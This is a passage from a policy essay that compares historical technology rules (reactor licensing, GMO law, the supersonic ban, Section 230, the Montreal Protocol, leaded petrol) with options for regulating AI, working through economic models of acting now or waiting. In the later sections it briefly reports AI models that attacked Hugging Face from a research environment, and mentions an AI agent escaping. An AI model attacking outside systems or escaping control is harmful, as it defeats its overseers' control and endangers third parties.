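US licensing rules for nuclear reactors developed around light-water designs, though no law required those designs. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes both existing US licensing routes as largely tailored to large light-water plants. A rule about replacing lost cooling water, for instance, does not fit a reactor cooled by molten salt, so the developer has to request an exemption or persuade the regulator that some other safeguard is as good.

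The original route for licensing US nuclear reactors dates from 1956. In 2019 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write rules that would suit any reactor design. The resulting framework, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. The NRC finished more than a year before its deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), but the work took about seven years.

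The old rules were not the main reason for light water's dominance. They made other designs slower and more expensive to license but did not forbid them, and in December 2023 the regulator approved construction of a test reactor cooled by molten salt under those rules. Light water also has fuel factories, trained operators and decades of data, and Part 53 does not give its rivals any of these.

### Regulating the method instead of the plant

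The European Union's law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) began with a Commission proposal in 1988 and took effect in the early 1990s. Scientists could already move genes between species, but had little experience of growing the resulting crops outdoors. Lawmakers therefore required a risk assessment and an authorisation before anyone released a GMO. They exempted older breeding methods, including some that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. A 2001 directive replaced the first law but kept both the authorisation requirement and the exemption.

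Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which can change a single chosen letter of DNA, arrived about a decade later. On 25 July 2018 the European Court of Justice held that the exemption from the GMO rules covered only methods with a long safety record, not those developed mostly since 2001. Wasmer (2019), in *Roads Forward for European GMO Policy*, reports that the ruling surprised regulators, some of whom had expected the rules not to apply to edited plants.

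Wasmer's example is barley that resists mildew because one of its genes, *Mlo*, no longer works. The gene can fail naturally, after radiation, or because a scientist edited it. Three breeders could produce barley with the same mutation, and only the one who used editing would need authorisation. An inspector with only the grain could not tell which breeder that was. The law covered gene editing, but officials could not detect a breach unless the breeder admitted it.

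Some businesses came to depend on the old law. VLOG, a German trade association for food made without genetic engineering, calls the reform unlawful in its *Legal opinion* and hopes a member state will challenge it in court. Public opinion mattered too. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) mentions the lingering effect of food scares in the 1990s, but says few Europeans now fear GMOs, perhaps because they almost never encounter them. Winter's *The EU's deregulation of NGT plants* notes that the EU has authorised only one modified variety for cultivation, and that some member states have opted out of growing it. A strict law was popular because voters were hostile to GMOs, and under that law they had little experience of GMOs that might have changed their minds.

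The directive also required the Commission to report on how the law was working, but according to Verfassungsblog, the Commission never did. In 1992 a European consumer organisation suggested that some products could move to a faster procedure once regulators had enough experience. The European Parliament approved such a change 34 years later, on 17 June 2026.

Under the new regulation, plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials verify them. Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026) explains that plants edited to tolerate herbicides do not qualify, and that more heavily altered plants stay under the old rules. The regulation took effect on 16 July 2026, but most of it will not apply until 17 July 2028.

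The harm from the delay is hard to measure because it consists mainly of crops that nobody developed. Wasmer expected most companies to stop developing edited plants for the European market after the judgment. Disease-resistant potatoes and apples now in development could reduce fungicide use. If some of them would otherwise have reached farms ten years earlier, the law caused extra spraying, though this doesn't appear in official statistics as an effect of the law.

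### More than fifty years without supersonic flight

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for about six months, and roughly a quarter of residents told interviewers they could never learn to live with the noise. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission.

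When the FAA restricted supersonic flight over land in 1973, it knew that it was limiting speed to control noise. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and that the agency expected quieter flight to become possible eventually. The rule was sensible given what people knew then, and the FAA allowed test flights so that manufacturers could show that the restriction was unnecessary.

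One way to keep people on the ground from hearing a sonic boom is to fly high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the shock waves upwards as they descend. In the right weather, they turn back before reaching anyone. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this on 10 February 2025. The ban would still have stopped it from carrying passengers this way, because the ban applied to any flight above the speed limit, whether or not anyone heard a boom.

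The FAA began work on noise standards for future supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed some in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. Congress asked for progress in 2018. The FAA proposed standards for take-off and landing in 2020, then shifted its effort to an international agreement. A presidential order of 6 June 2025 told it to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* gives the deadline as 3 December 2025. The FAA missed that date and published its proposal on 2 July 2026. A bill that would force the change passed the House in March and a Senate committee in July. The ban was still in force in early December 2026.

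No industry depended on the ban. People under the flight paths benefited from the quiet, but few would have thought about the rule that protected it. The ban lasted partly because it prevented the growth of an industry that would have campaigned against it. As Freitas-Groff's account of policy persistence would suggest, a rule can survive for decades simply because too few people care enough to change it.

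The ban may have done little harm for most of that time. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the ban. Concorde could fly at full speed across the Atlantic, yet only 14 of them entered airline service, and they burned so much fuel that no other airliner followed. The ban probably did more harm once engineers could reduce the boom, because it closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles to any new company.

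The replacement could become outdated in a similar way. It would allow supersonic flight only if the pressure change on the ground stayed within 0.11 pounds per square foot. NASA is testing the X-59, an aircraft whose shape turns the boom into a much softer thump. The proposed limit would still ban an airliner of that kind from flying at supersonic speed if its thump exceeded 0.11, even if people below hardly minded it. The FAA calls the limit interim and plans a further rule by June 2027. But the international standard for such aircraft is not due until about 2031, and the history of Price-Anderson is a reason to doubt that interim rules will be temporary.

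### Section 230 and the early internet

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, was legally the publisher of a defamatory message a user had posted. The main reason was that Prodigy removed some offensive posts. A company that removed nothing would have been safer, so the ruling gave online services a reason to stop moderating.

Congress reversed this in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under it, no online service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. About 40 million people used the internet at the time, mostly for email, forums and simple web pages. Google was founded two years later, and Facebook eight years later.

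Much of the law's reach came from judges. In 1997 a federal appeals court heard the case of a man who had complained repeatedly to America Online about an anonymous user's posts, which falsely accused him of selling T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing. The court held that the company was not liable even after it knew about the posts, and most other courts followed. Congress could have amended the law to override this reading, but it did not.

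Section 230 came to protect search engines, shops with customer reviews, social networks and Wikipedia. Their operators designed these services around it, since no company could check billions of posts before publishing them. In 2018 Congress removed the protection for some claims about sex trafficking, and Craigslist closed its personal ads within days. The main protection was still in force in 2026.

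Critics have failed to repeal Section 230 partly because some think platforms remove too little content and others think they remove too much. Most legislators might prefer some other law, even if no single alternative has majority support. Lawyers have instead found ways around Section 230. The states that sued Meta in 2023 focused on how the company had designed its services rather than on what users had posted.

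It is still unclear whether Section 230 has done more good than harm. Europe is a rough comparison, because since 2000 its law has protected a service that hosts other people's posts only until it learns of illegal content. No European company became as large as Google or Facebook, but Europe also had less venture capital and many languages. Europeans who used the same American platforms complained of many of the same harms, which suggests that Section 230 was not the only cause of those harms.

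### Guidelines that scientists could revise

Biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another in the early 1970s. Some planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. If the altered bacterium escaped from the laboratory, it could conceivably spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments.

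About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Nobody knew how large the risk was, so they recommended stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory protection, from an ordinary bench to sealed rooms with airlocks. They also required some work to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and prohibited a few experiments.

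Researchers then tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The NIH had already relaxed the guidelines in 1978, and relaxed them again in 1980 and afterwards. By the early 1980s scientists could do most recombinant DNA experiments without prior approval. American regulators approved human insulin from modified bacteria in 1982, so the early restrictions did not hold the industry back for long.

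The guidelines could change quickly because the NIH controlled them. Legislators introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, but none passed. If one of these bills had written the 1976 precautions into law, Congress would have had to pass another to relax them, probably after most politicians had lost interest.

This case has two weaknesses as a model for AI. The guidelines were binding only on institutions that took NIH money, and private companies complied voluntarily. The people revising them also came largely from the profession that wanted them relaxed. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of work, which supports their judgment so far. But a committee of AI developers that loosened AI rules would deserve more suspicion, because far more money would be at stake.

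Early rules also did not drive biotechnology away. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1976 and passed an ordinance on the research the next year, but it later became one of the world's main centres for the industry. The NIH guidelines are still in force, and a 2024 revision extended them to gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population.

### A treaty that countries could tighten without ratifying it again

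Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, they were still unsure whether CFCs had caused the hole.

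The first version required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Some CFCs stay in the air for about a hundred years, so this would have slowed the damage without stopping it. But the treaty included a procedure for changing its own targets:

1. Panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years.
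2. Any country in the treaty may propose a stricter timetable for a chemical already on the list.
3. The countries try to agree unanimously. If they cannot, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries.
4. The new timetable binds every member about six months after formal notice, without another round of ratification.

In 1990 members of the Montreal Protocol replaced their target of halving CFC use with a plan to end it by 2000. Two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries, while developing countries had until 2010. Adding a new chemical to the treaty is slower than tightening limits on one it already covers, because it needs a formal amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products, do not damage ozone but do warm the climate.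 In 2016 members agreed to an amendment to reduce HFCs, which took effect in 2019.

Other factors besides the procedure helped the treaty succeed. A few large chemical companies made most CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes, which made a strict timetable less of a threat to them. Richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Scientists can also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

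All UN member states now belong to the treaty. According to a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Although the treaty adapted well, it could not prevent decades of damage from gases already in the air.

### Leaded petrol, a century of waiting

General Motors chemists discovered in 1921 that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and a US public health official was warned about the new fuel in 1922, before it went on sale. In October 1924 five workers died after making the compound at a New Jersey refinery.

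Sales of leaded petrol stopped while an expert committee investigated. The committee had about seven months, and in January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban. It warned that the danger might grow if many more people used the fuel, and urged the government to keep studying it. The government did not, and scientists paid by the industry dominated the subject for about forty years. Companies could sell leaded petrol without proving it was safe, and nobody else had the money to demonstrate the harm.

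By the 1960s refineries, engines and filling stations all depended on leaded petrol, although no law required anyone to use lead. This changed when American carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet new air pollution rules, because lead ruins the converters. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore ordered large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974, and separately required refiners to reduce the lead in other petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent.

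The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and the European Union did so from 2000, with a few temporary exceptions. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. In 2026 many small piston-engined aircraft in the United States still used leaded fuel.

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans then alive had been exposed to harmful amounts of lead as young children. They calculated that leaded petrol had lowered the population's IQ by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person on average. The estimate depends on how closely childhood lead levels predict IQ, but even a quarter of that loss would be very large. Exposure fell within a few years once regulators acted, but the harm to people who had already grown up could not be undone.

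Waiting to regulate a technology until more is known about it is useful only if somebody does the research in the meantime. Experts asked the right question about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but governments never paid for the research to answer it.

### Law, investment and public opinion

One way to tell what kept each arrangement in place is to consider what would have happened if a legislature had repealed the rule. If conduct would have changed quickly, the law was the main obstacle. If little would have changed, investment or public opinion was probably more important.

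By this test, light-water reactors became entrenched mostly through investment, and leaded petrol entirely through investment and lobbying. The supersonic ban is closer to lock-in by law, although repealing it would have achieved little before engineers learned to reduce the sonic boom. European restrictions on genetically modified crops lasted because of both law and public opinion, since supermarkets could have refused to stock the crops even if growing them had been legal. Section 230 began as a legal choice, and investment then made it expensive to reverse.

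| Case | Began | Main reason it lasted or changed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability cap | 1957 | Law, with an industry to defend it | Renewed until the end of 2065 |
| Light-water reactors and their licensing | 1950s | Investment, reinforced by law | Still dominant; new licensing route since April 2026 |
| European GMO law | 1990 | Law and public opinion | Lighter rules for some edited plants from July 2028 |
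| US ban on supersonic flight over land | 1973 | Law, with few people seeking change | In force; repeal proposed |
| Section 230 | 1996 | Law, then investment | In force, with an exception added in 2018 |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | 1976 | An agency could revise them | In force, but much relaxed |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | Members could tighten it | In force, and much stricter |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | Investment, with no early ban | No longer sold for cars |

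The distinction matters for the adviser because repealing a law does not undo the investments made to comply with it. A testing requirement that developers meet with a few staff and some computing time would be fairly easy to change. It would be much harder to change a rule that led them to build special data centres, or that created a profession of licensed AI auditors.

### What eight remembered cases can support

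These cases are famous because something interesting happened. Few people write about a rule on elevator cables that an agency quietly updated every few years. Suppose only 5 per cent of early technology rules cause serious trouble by lasting too long, and people remember half of those but only 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 rules, people would remember 25 troublesome ones and about 10 others, so more than 70 per cent of the rules they remembered would be troublesome, compared with 5 per cent of all the rules.

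Five long-lasting rules in eight cases don't show that most early rules become locked in. Freitas-Groff's study of state policies is a far better guide to how long an average rule lasts, though it includes few rules about new technology.

The cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. The Montreal Protocol had a good adjustment procedure, but there were also cheap substitutes and only a small number of manufacturers. A flexible agency administered the recombinant DNA guidelines, but the feared danger also turned out to be small. An AI law could copy the procedure or the agency without having the same favorable circumstances.

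A single case can refute a claim that something always happens. Price-Anderson shows that an expiry date does not guarantee that a law will expire. European GMO law shows that officials may ignore a duty to review, and the Montreal Protocol shows that nearly 200 countries can tighten a rule repeatedly without starting again. Leaded petrol shows that a legislature cannot always wait safely for better evidence. Together, these cases also count against a simple choice between early and late regulation. The Asilomar guidelines and the supersonic ban were both early rules, made with little knowledge and in the expectation of better evidence. The NIH relaxed its rules within three years, whereas the FAA took more than fifty to propose ending the ban.

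### What is different about AI

The most obvious difference between nuclear reactors and AI is speed. American regulators took about seven years to write Part 53 after Congress ordered it, and few people considered this a failure, because reactor designs change slowly and a reactor can run for sixty years. AI developers now release major models several times a year. If a law based its tests on the features of one generation of models, a seven-year revision would finish more than a dozen generations too late.

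AI is also much more general than supersonic aircraft or CFCs. A regulator could measure the sonic boom on the ground or the CFCs in the air, and that one measurement covered most of what mattered. No single measurement could show that a model was safe for giving medical advice, writing software and advising a minister. CFCs are a partial counterexample, since they had dozens of uses and governments still controlled them through the few companies that made them. The same approach would suit the most capable AI models while few companies can train them, but it would become less effective as more companies learn how.

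None of these earlier products could do legal work. A nuclear company had to hire people to draft its case for extending the cap on its liability. An AI company can use its own models to write thousands of comments on a proposed rule or, as the models in SOCIOHack did, to search the final text for gaps. A company could do this to defend an old rule as easily as to attack it, so AI might strengthen whichever side already had more to gain.

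Regulators could use AI too, but it would speed up only part of their work. The European reform of gene editing will have taken ten years, from a court judgment in July 2018 to July 2028. The Commission spent about 59 months on a study and a draft law. Bargaining between governments and parliament, much of it about patents, took another 35 months, and businesses then got 25 months to prepare. If AI had cut the study and drafting by nine-tenths, to about six months, the reform would still have taken five and a half years. Most of the remaining delay came from disagreement over who should profit from the new plants, which faster drafting would not have settled.

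## Deciding whether to act now or wait

Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the bill is the right rule for AI as it turns out. A right rule is worth 100, in whatever units the legislature uses to weigh benefits and harms, and a wrong one costs 60. Passing the bill now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36

The legislature could instead wait until it knows whether the rule is right. AI does some harm in the meantime, which costs 10, and the legislature may no longer be able to act when the time comes. Call the probability that it still can *w*. A legislature that waits will pass the bill only if the rule is right, so waiting is worth

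*w* × 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 60*w* − 10

Waiting is better only if this exceeds 36, which requires *w* to be above about 0.77.

Quick repeal makes acting more attractive. If the legislature would repeal half of all wrong rules before they did any damage, acting is worth 48 and waiting is better only if *w* is above about 0.97. Half is optimistic for an ordinary law. The rates Berry and colleagues found for federal programmes imply that Congress would change or end only about 37 per cent of them within ten years.

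| Chance the rule is right | Waiting wins if *w* is above | The same, if the legislature repeals half of wrong rules in time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 0.98 | Never |

These figures assume that waiting is certain to reveal the answer. Suppose instead that the chance is only 50 per cent, and that if the answer remains unknown, the legislature passes the bill later based on the same odds as today. Waiting is then worth 48*w* − 10, so *w* has to be above 0.96 for waiting to be better than acting now. If the chance of learning the answer is below about 42 per cent, acting now is better even when the legislature is certain to be able to act later. The decision therefore depends on how people would learn whether AI is dangerous, which economists have modelled in several ways.

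### When time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that learns about a new technology's danger only as time passes. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster but may lead to a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, whether or not anyone is using the technology. If a disaster does happen, some sectors that adopted the technology cannot switch back.

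A sector should adopt the new technology once

extra output this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if the sector is stuck

where *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly chance that it strikes if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the paper's example these start at 20, 5 and 50 per cent, and multiply to 0.5 per cent. If hospitals would lose $40 billion by being stuck with harmful AI, they should wait until it adds more than $200 million a year.

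After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to about 8 per cent. The best path therefore starts slowly, with the least dangerous sectors, and then speeds up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Under the formula, 78 per cent of sectors use the slower-improving technology by year 40, but only 30 per cent use the faster-improving one.

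This result is surprising because a faster technology offers more, but its potential damage also grows with its abilities, and a short delay gives up little compared with the very large benefits still to come. The abstract of the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) limits the result to damages that are large and proportional to productivity.

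The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve little weight because the mathematics works only if growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, 4 per cent in the example. Transformative AI could easily raise growth above that. The more useful result is that companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy the two economists examine is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let other sectors decide whether to adopt it.

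### When only use reveals it

A laboratory test can show that a chatbot explains algebra correctly, but not whether pupils who rely on it for a year stop learning. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that harm becomes visible only through use. In its two-period model, the more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

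Suppose full use brings benefits of 10 in each period but would do damage of 20 if AI is harmful, which has a probability of 60 per cent. The second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. One period of use is worth 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2, so a regulator who could learn nothing would refuse. But one period of full use settles the question, and there is a 40 per cent chance that AI is safe and the second period brings 10:

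−2 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6

It is therefore worth accepting an expected loss now in order to find out. With benefit *b*, damage *d*, discount factor *δ* and probability of harm *μ*, full use is best as long as

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*)

which is about 0.66 here, compared with 0.5 if nobody learned anything. (The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.)

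All this assumes that the regulator can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. If the regulator can't, partial use is often best. With the same numbers, a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 40 per cent should start with about 78 per cent of full use instead of all of it. One who puts it at 52 per cent should start with about 46 per cent instead of none.

Gans writes mainly about harms that society could absorb and then correct, such as job losses and misinformation. If the damage were 1,000 instead of 20, the same formula would allow full use only when the probability of harm was below 2 per cent. The argument for learning through use is therefore good for chatbots in schools but poor for models that might help someone start a pandemic.

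*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) also finds that holding companies liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology beforehand. Its model caps the harm at twice the value of one step of technical progress, so the finding does not apply to a disaster whose damages are many times what the developer could pay.

### Trials before approval

A trial release lets a regulator learn from use while exposing fewer people. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that this can be the best policy when developers expect less harm from their product than the regulator does. If the regulator expects little harm, it lets the developer release the product to everyone. Otherwise it caps the number of users in a trial, then uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal.

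A charge for actual harm would not achieve this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. A tax set in advance could work if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on users works whatever the developer believes.

The best number of trial users is

*κ* × (*α*Λ*N*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

up to a maximum of *κ*, the number that is certain to produce an answer. *N* is the whole population, *α* describes how informative small trials are, and Λ is the expected future gain from learning divided by the expected net harm to society from each trial user. Suppose *N* is 100 million, *κ* is 1 million, *α* is 0.5 and Λ is 0.01. The best trial then has 250,000 users and a 50 per cent chance of producing an answer. A developer that worried less about the harm might put Λ at 0.016 and choose 640,000.

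Britain's financial regulator introduced trials of this kind in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model so the company could learn about the risks.

Guerreiro and colleagues' main assumption is that harm rises in proportion to the number of users. This fits a chatbot that spreads false rumours, but not an AI agent that escapes. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in OpenAI's research environment, so a limit on public users would have made no difference. The proposal also cannot help with a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall it after a bad result. They accept that when a release is irreversible, the regulator can only allow it or forbid it.

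### The race against the industry's influence

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that regulators become less able to act on AI's dangers as evidence of those dangers improves, because people learn about AI by using it, and wider use makes the industry richer and more powerful. An industry's political power depends on how many voters it can influence, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has, and whether its supporters live where elections are close.

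Callander gives no equations, but the worked choice can show how such a race might go. Suppose waiting now loses 5 a year. Each year halves the chance that the answer is still unknown, while *w* falls by more each year.

| Length of wait | Chance the answer is known | *w* | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 0.95 | 40.6 |
| 2 years | 75% | 0.85 | 35.9 |
| 3 years | 87.5% | 0.70 | 24.9 |

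Acting at once is worth 36, so waiting one year is best and waiting three years is much worse than not waiting. If *w* were only 0.85 after the first year, acting at once would be slightly better. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how fast *w* falls. As a warning, Callander points to another new industry, cryptocurrency, whose companies had hardly existed fifteen years earlier but were the largest political donors in the 2024 US elections.

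The first companies to succeed can also use political power to lock in their technology, by lobbying for standards that suit their own methods. Later companies then copy those methods to avoid being regulated out of the market, and nobody explores the alternatives. In Arthur's model, an early lead grows because buyers follow each other, but here the leading companies use the law to protect their lead.

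Callander suggests two ways to slow the industry's side of the race. A legislature could give power over AI to an independent agency early, before companies are strong enough to choose a friendlier one. It could also keep the industry politically divided, for example by separating the companies with the most money from those that employ the most people. Breaking up an industry would be a large intervention based on an untested theory. Choosing an agency early is a much smaller step, and the adviser's bill could do it in one clause.

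### Precaution

The strictest version of the precautionary principle forbids anything that might endanger the public until its developers prove it safe. There is a serious argument for this rule, even though nobody could have proved the first aeroplane safe. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI with an epidemic. A government that closes its borders in the first week acts on poor information but may stop the disease. If it waits six months, it will know far more, but closing the borders may achieve nothing.

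The worked example gives the same result if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose waiting brings a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that the bill would prevent, with a loss of 1,000. This reduces the value of waiting by 50, to 60*w* − 60. Even a legislature that was certain it could act later (*w* = 1) would gain nothing by waiting.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) raises three objections to the strict principle. It ignores the harm that regulation can do. Restrictions in democracies may not make the world safer if authoritarian states keep developing AI. And powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, in which case delaying it could also lead to a vast number of deaths.

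The third reply shows that catastrophes are possible on both sides, so the adviser needs some idea of how likely each one is, not only how large. A defender of precaution can still answer that it would delay most of the benefits of AI by only a few years, whereas nobody could undo a disaster such as extinction. This is a good reason to restrict the few uses that could cause irreversible harm, but not to delay everything else. The European Union's version of the principle already weighs the downsides of regulating against those of doing nothing, and Winter and Bullock think it may be compatible with their own proposal.

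### Leaving it to the market

Writers such as Adam Thierer want "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise leave AI developers alone. They can point to many rules that legislators based on bad guesses. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping of music, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. Strict regulation of nuclear power may have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution, because countries burned more coal and gas instead.

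Supporters of this view might think an AI rule written today has at most a 40 per cent chance of being right. At 40 per cent, acting is worth only 4, and waiting is better if *w* is above 0.35. They can agree with defenders of early action about how politics works but disagree about the bill, because they disagree about how much legislators know.

Winter and Bullock reply that this view depends on the unstated assumption that AI will never become very powerful. Hardly anybody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important in war, governments will regulate it, and those that have not prepared are more likely to do it badly.

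A second argument for leaving AI alone is that regulation would let China win. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, answers that no country keeps a lead for long, since the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A country that gives up safety rules permanently therefore gains an advantage that lasts only months. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a permanent lead. But if the gap is so small, a badly designed rule that causes a few months' delay could lose a country its lead. Abiri's claim that environmental rules "created Tesla and BYD" is too simple, since both companies also had large subsidies and good engineers.

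### Building the capacity to act

Winter and Bullock's own proposal is to avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing the government to regulate well later. They call this radical optionality, after the economic idea of option value, which is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. It rests on four assumptions:

- Transformative AI may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
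- It will have military uses, so governments will have to oversee it eventually.
- Governments need years to build the necessary expertise.

They would require developers to report safety information to the government and publish the less sensitive parts, and independent auditors would check both. Employees who report serious dangers would have legal protection even if their company had broken no law. Governments would also hire more experts, test models themselves, set security standards for AI laboratories and share what they learn with allies. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided what should replace them. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

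These measures can change which option is better in the worked example. If *w* is 0.7, waiting is worth 32 and acting now is better. Suppose a programme that costs 2 raises *w* to 0.85, because officials could draft and enforce a law quickly when they needed one. Waiting is then worth 60 × 0.85 − 10 − 2 = 39, which beats acting now. Reporting also makes the legislature more likely to learn something by waiting.

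Winter and Bullock use "radical" to refer to spending, and argue that governments should spend almost without limit because even a 5 per cent chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the cost. This resembles the precautionary argument they reject, in which a small chance of an enormous effect outweighs everything else, but it is more reasonable here because the cost is only money. However, governments are also short of skilled people, and a large budget does not quickly produce more of them.

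Winter and Bullock answer four objections. One is that officials given new powers will start to see reasons to use them. They reply that most of the measures they propose only provide information, and that elected politicians should supervise the rest. The burden looks small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have emailed the government every few months.

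A second objection is that flexible agencies are less democratic than legislatures. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democracy conflict, but argue that an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic emergency measures, which would be even less democratic.

The objection they take most seriously is that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents. They therefore left wider emergency powers out of their proposal and favour requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They answer the last objection, that private regulators could do the job, by arguing that somebody has to license those regulators and that a voluntary scheme cannot bind a company that refuses to join.

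Political interference is a larger problem than these answers suggest. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A reader commenting on an article by Bullock (2026) points out that this makes it harder to build an expert staff. The ruling also weakens Callander's hope that an independent agency could resist the industry.

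### Does radical optionality suit the industry?

Someone could also object that the proposal gives AI companies what they want, since it delays the burdens on them or never imposes them. If Callander is right, the companies will also be best able to resist those burdens later. Abiri makes a similar charge against deregulation, which he thinks persists because it serves companies that prefer freedom to accountability.

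The large developers have accepted much of the programme. None of the companies covered by the Biden reporting rule objected to its basic idea, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed a larger role for the government body that tests models. Bullock expects companies to benefit, because they may prefer competent, targeted regulation to whatever an angry public would demand after a disaster.

A policy can suit an industry and still be good for everyone else. More importantly, at least part of the industry evidently does not think even these light transparency laws suit it. The New York legislator Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act, which requires developers to publish their safety policies and which Winter and Bullock describe as sensible. When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, political groups with industry funding campaigned against him.

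The charge has more force against what the proposal leaves out, which is the legal power to stop a model's release. Without that power, even an agency that knew exactly which model was dangerous would need a new law to block the release, and *w* would depend on politics after all.

### What the 2026 elections suggest about *w*

The best recent evidence on the politics comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026. Much of the campaign money on AI came from super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the largest industry network, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan,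 2026) reported that the industry aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them.

This seemed to work at first. Leading the Future and its main opponent, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to figures from The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing Bores, who lost in June. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the AI super PACs were changing tactics after a backlash in both parties. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to close general election races.

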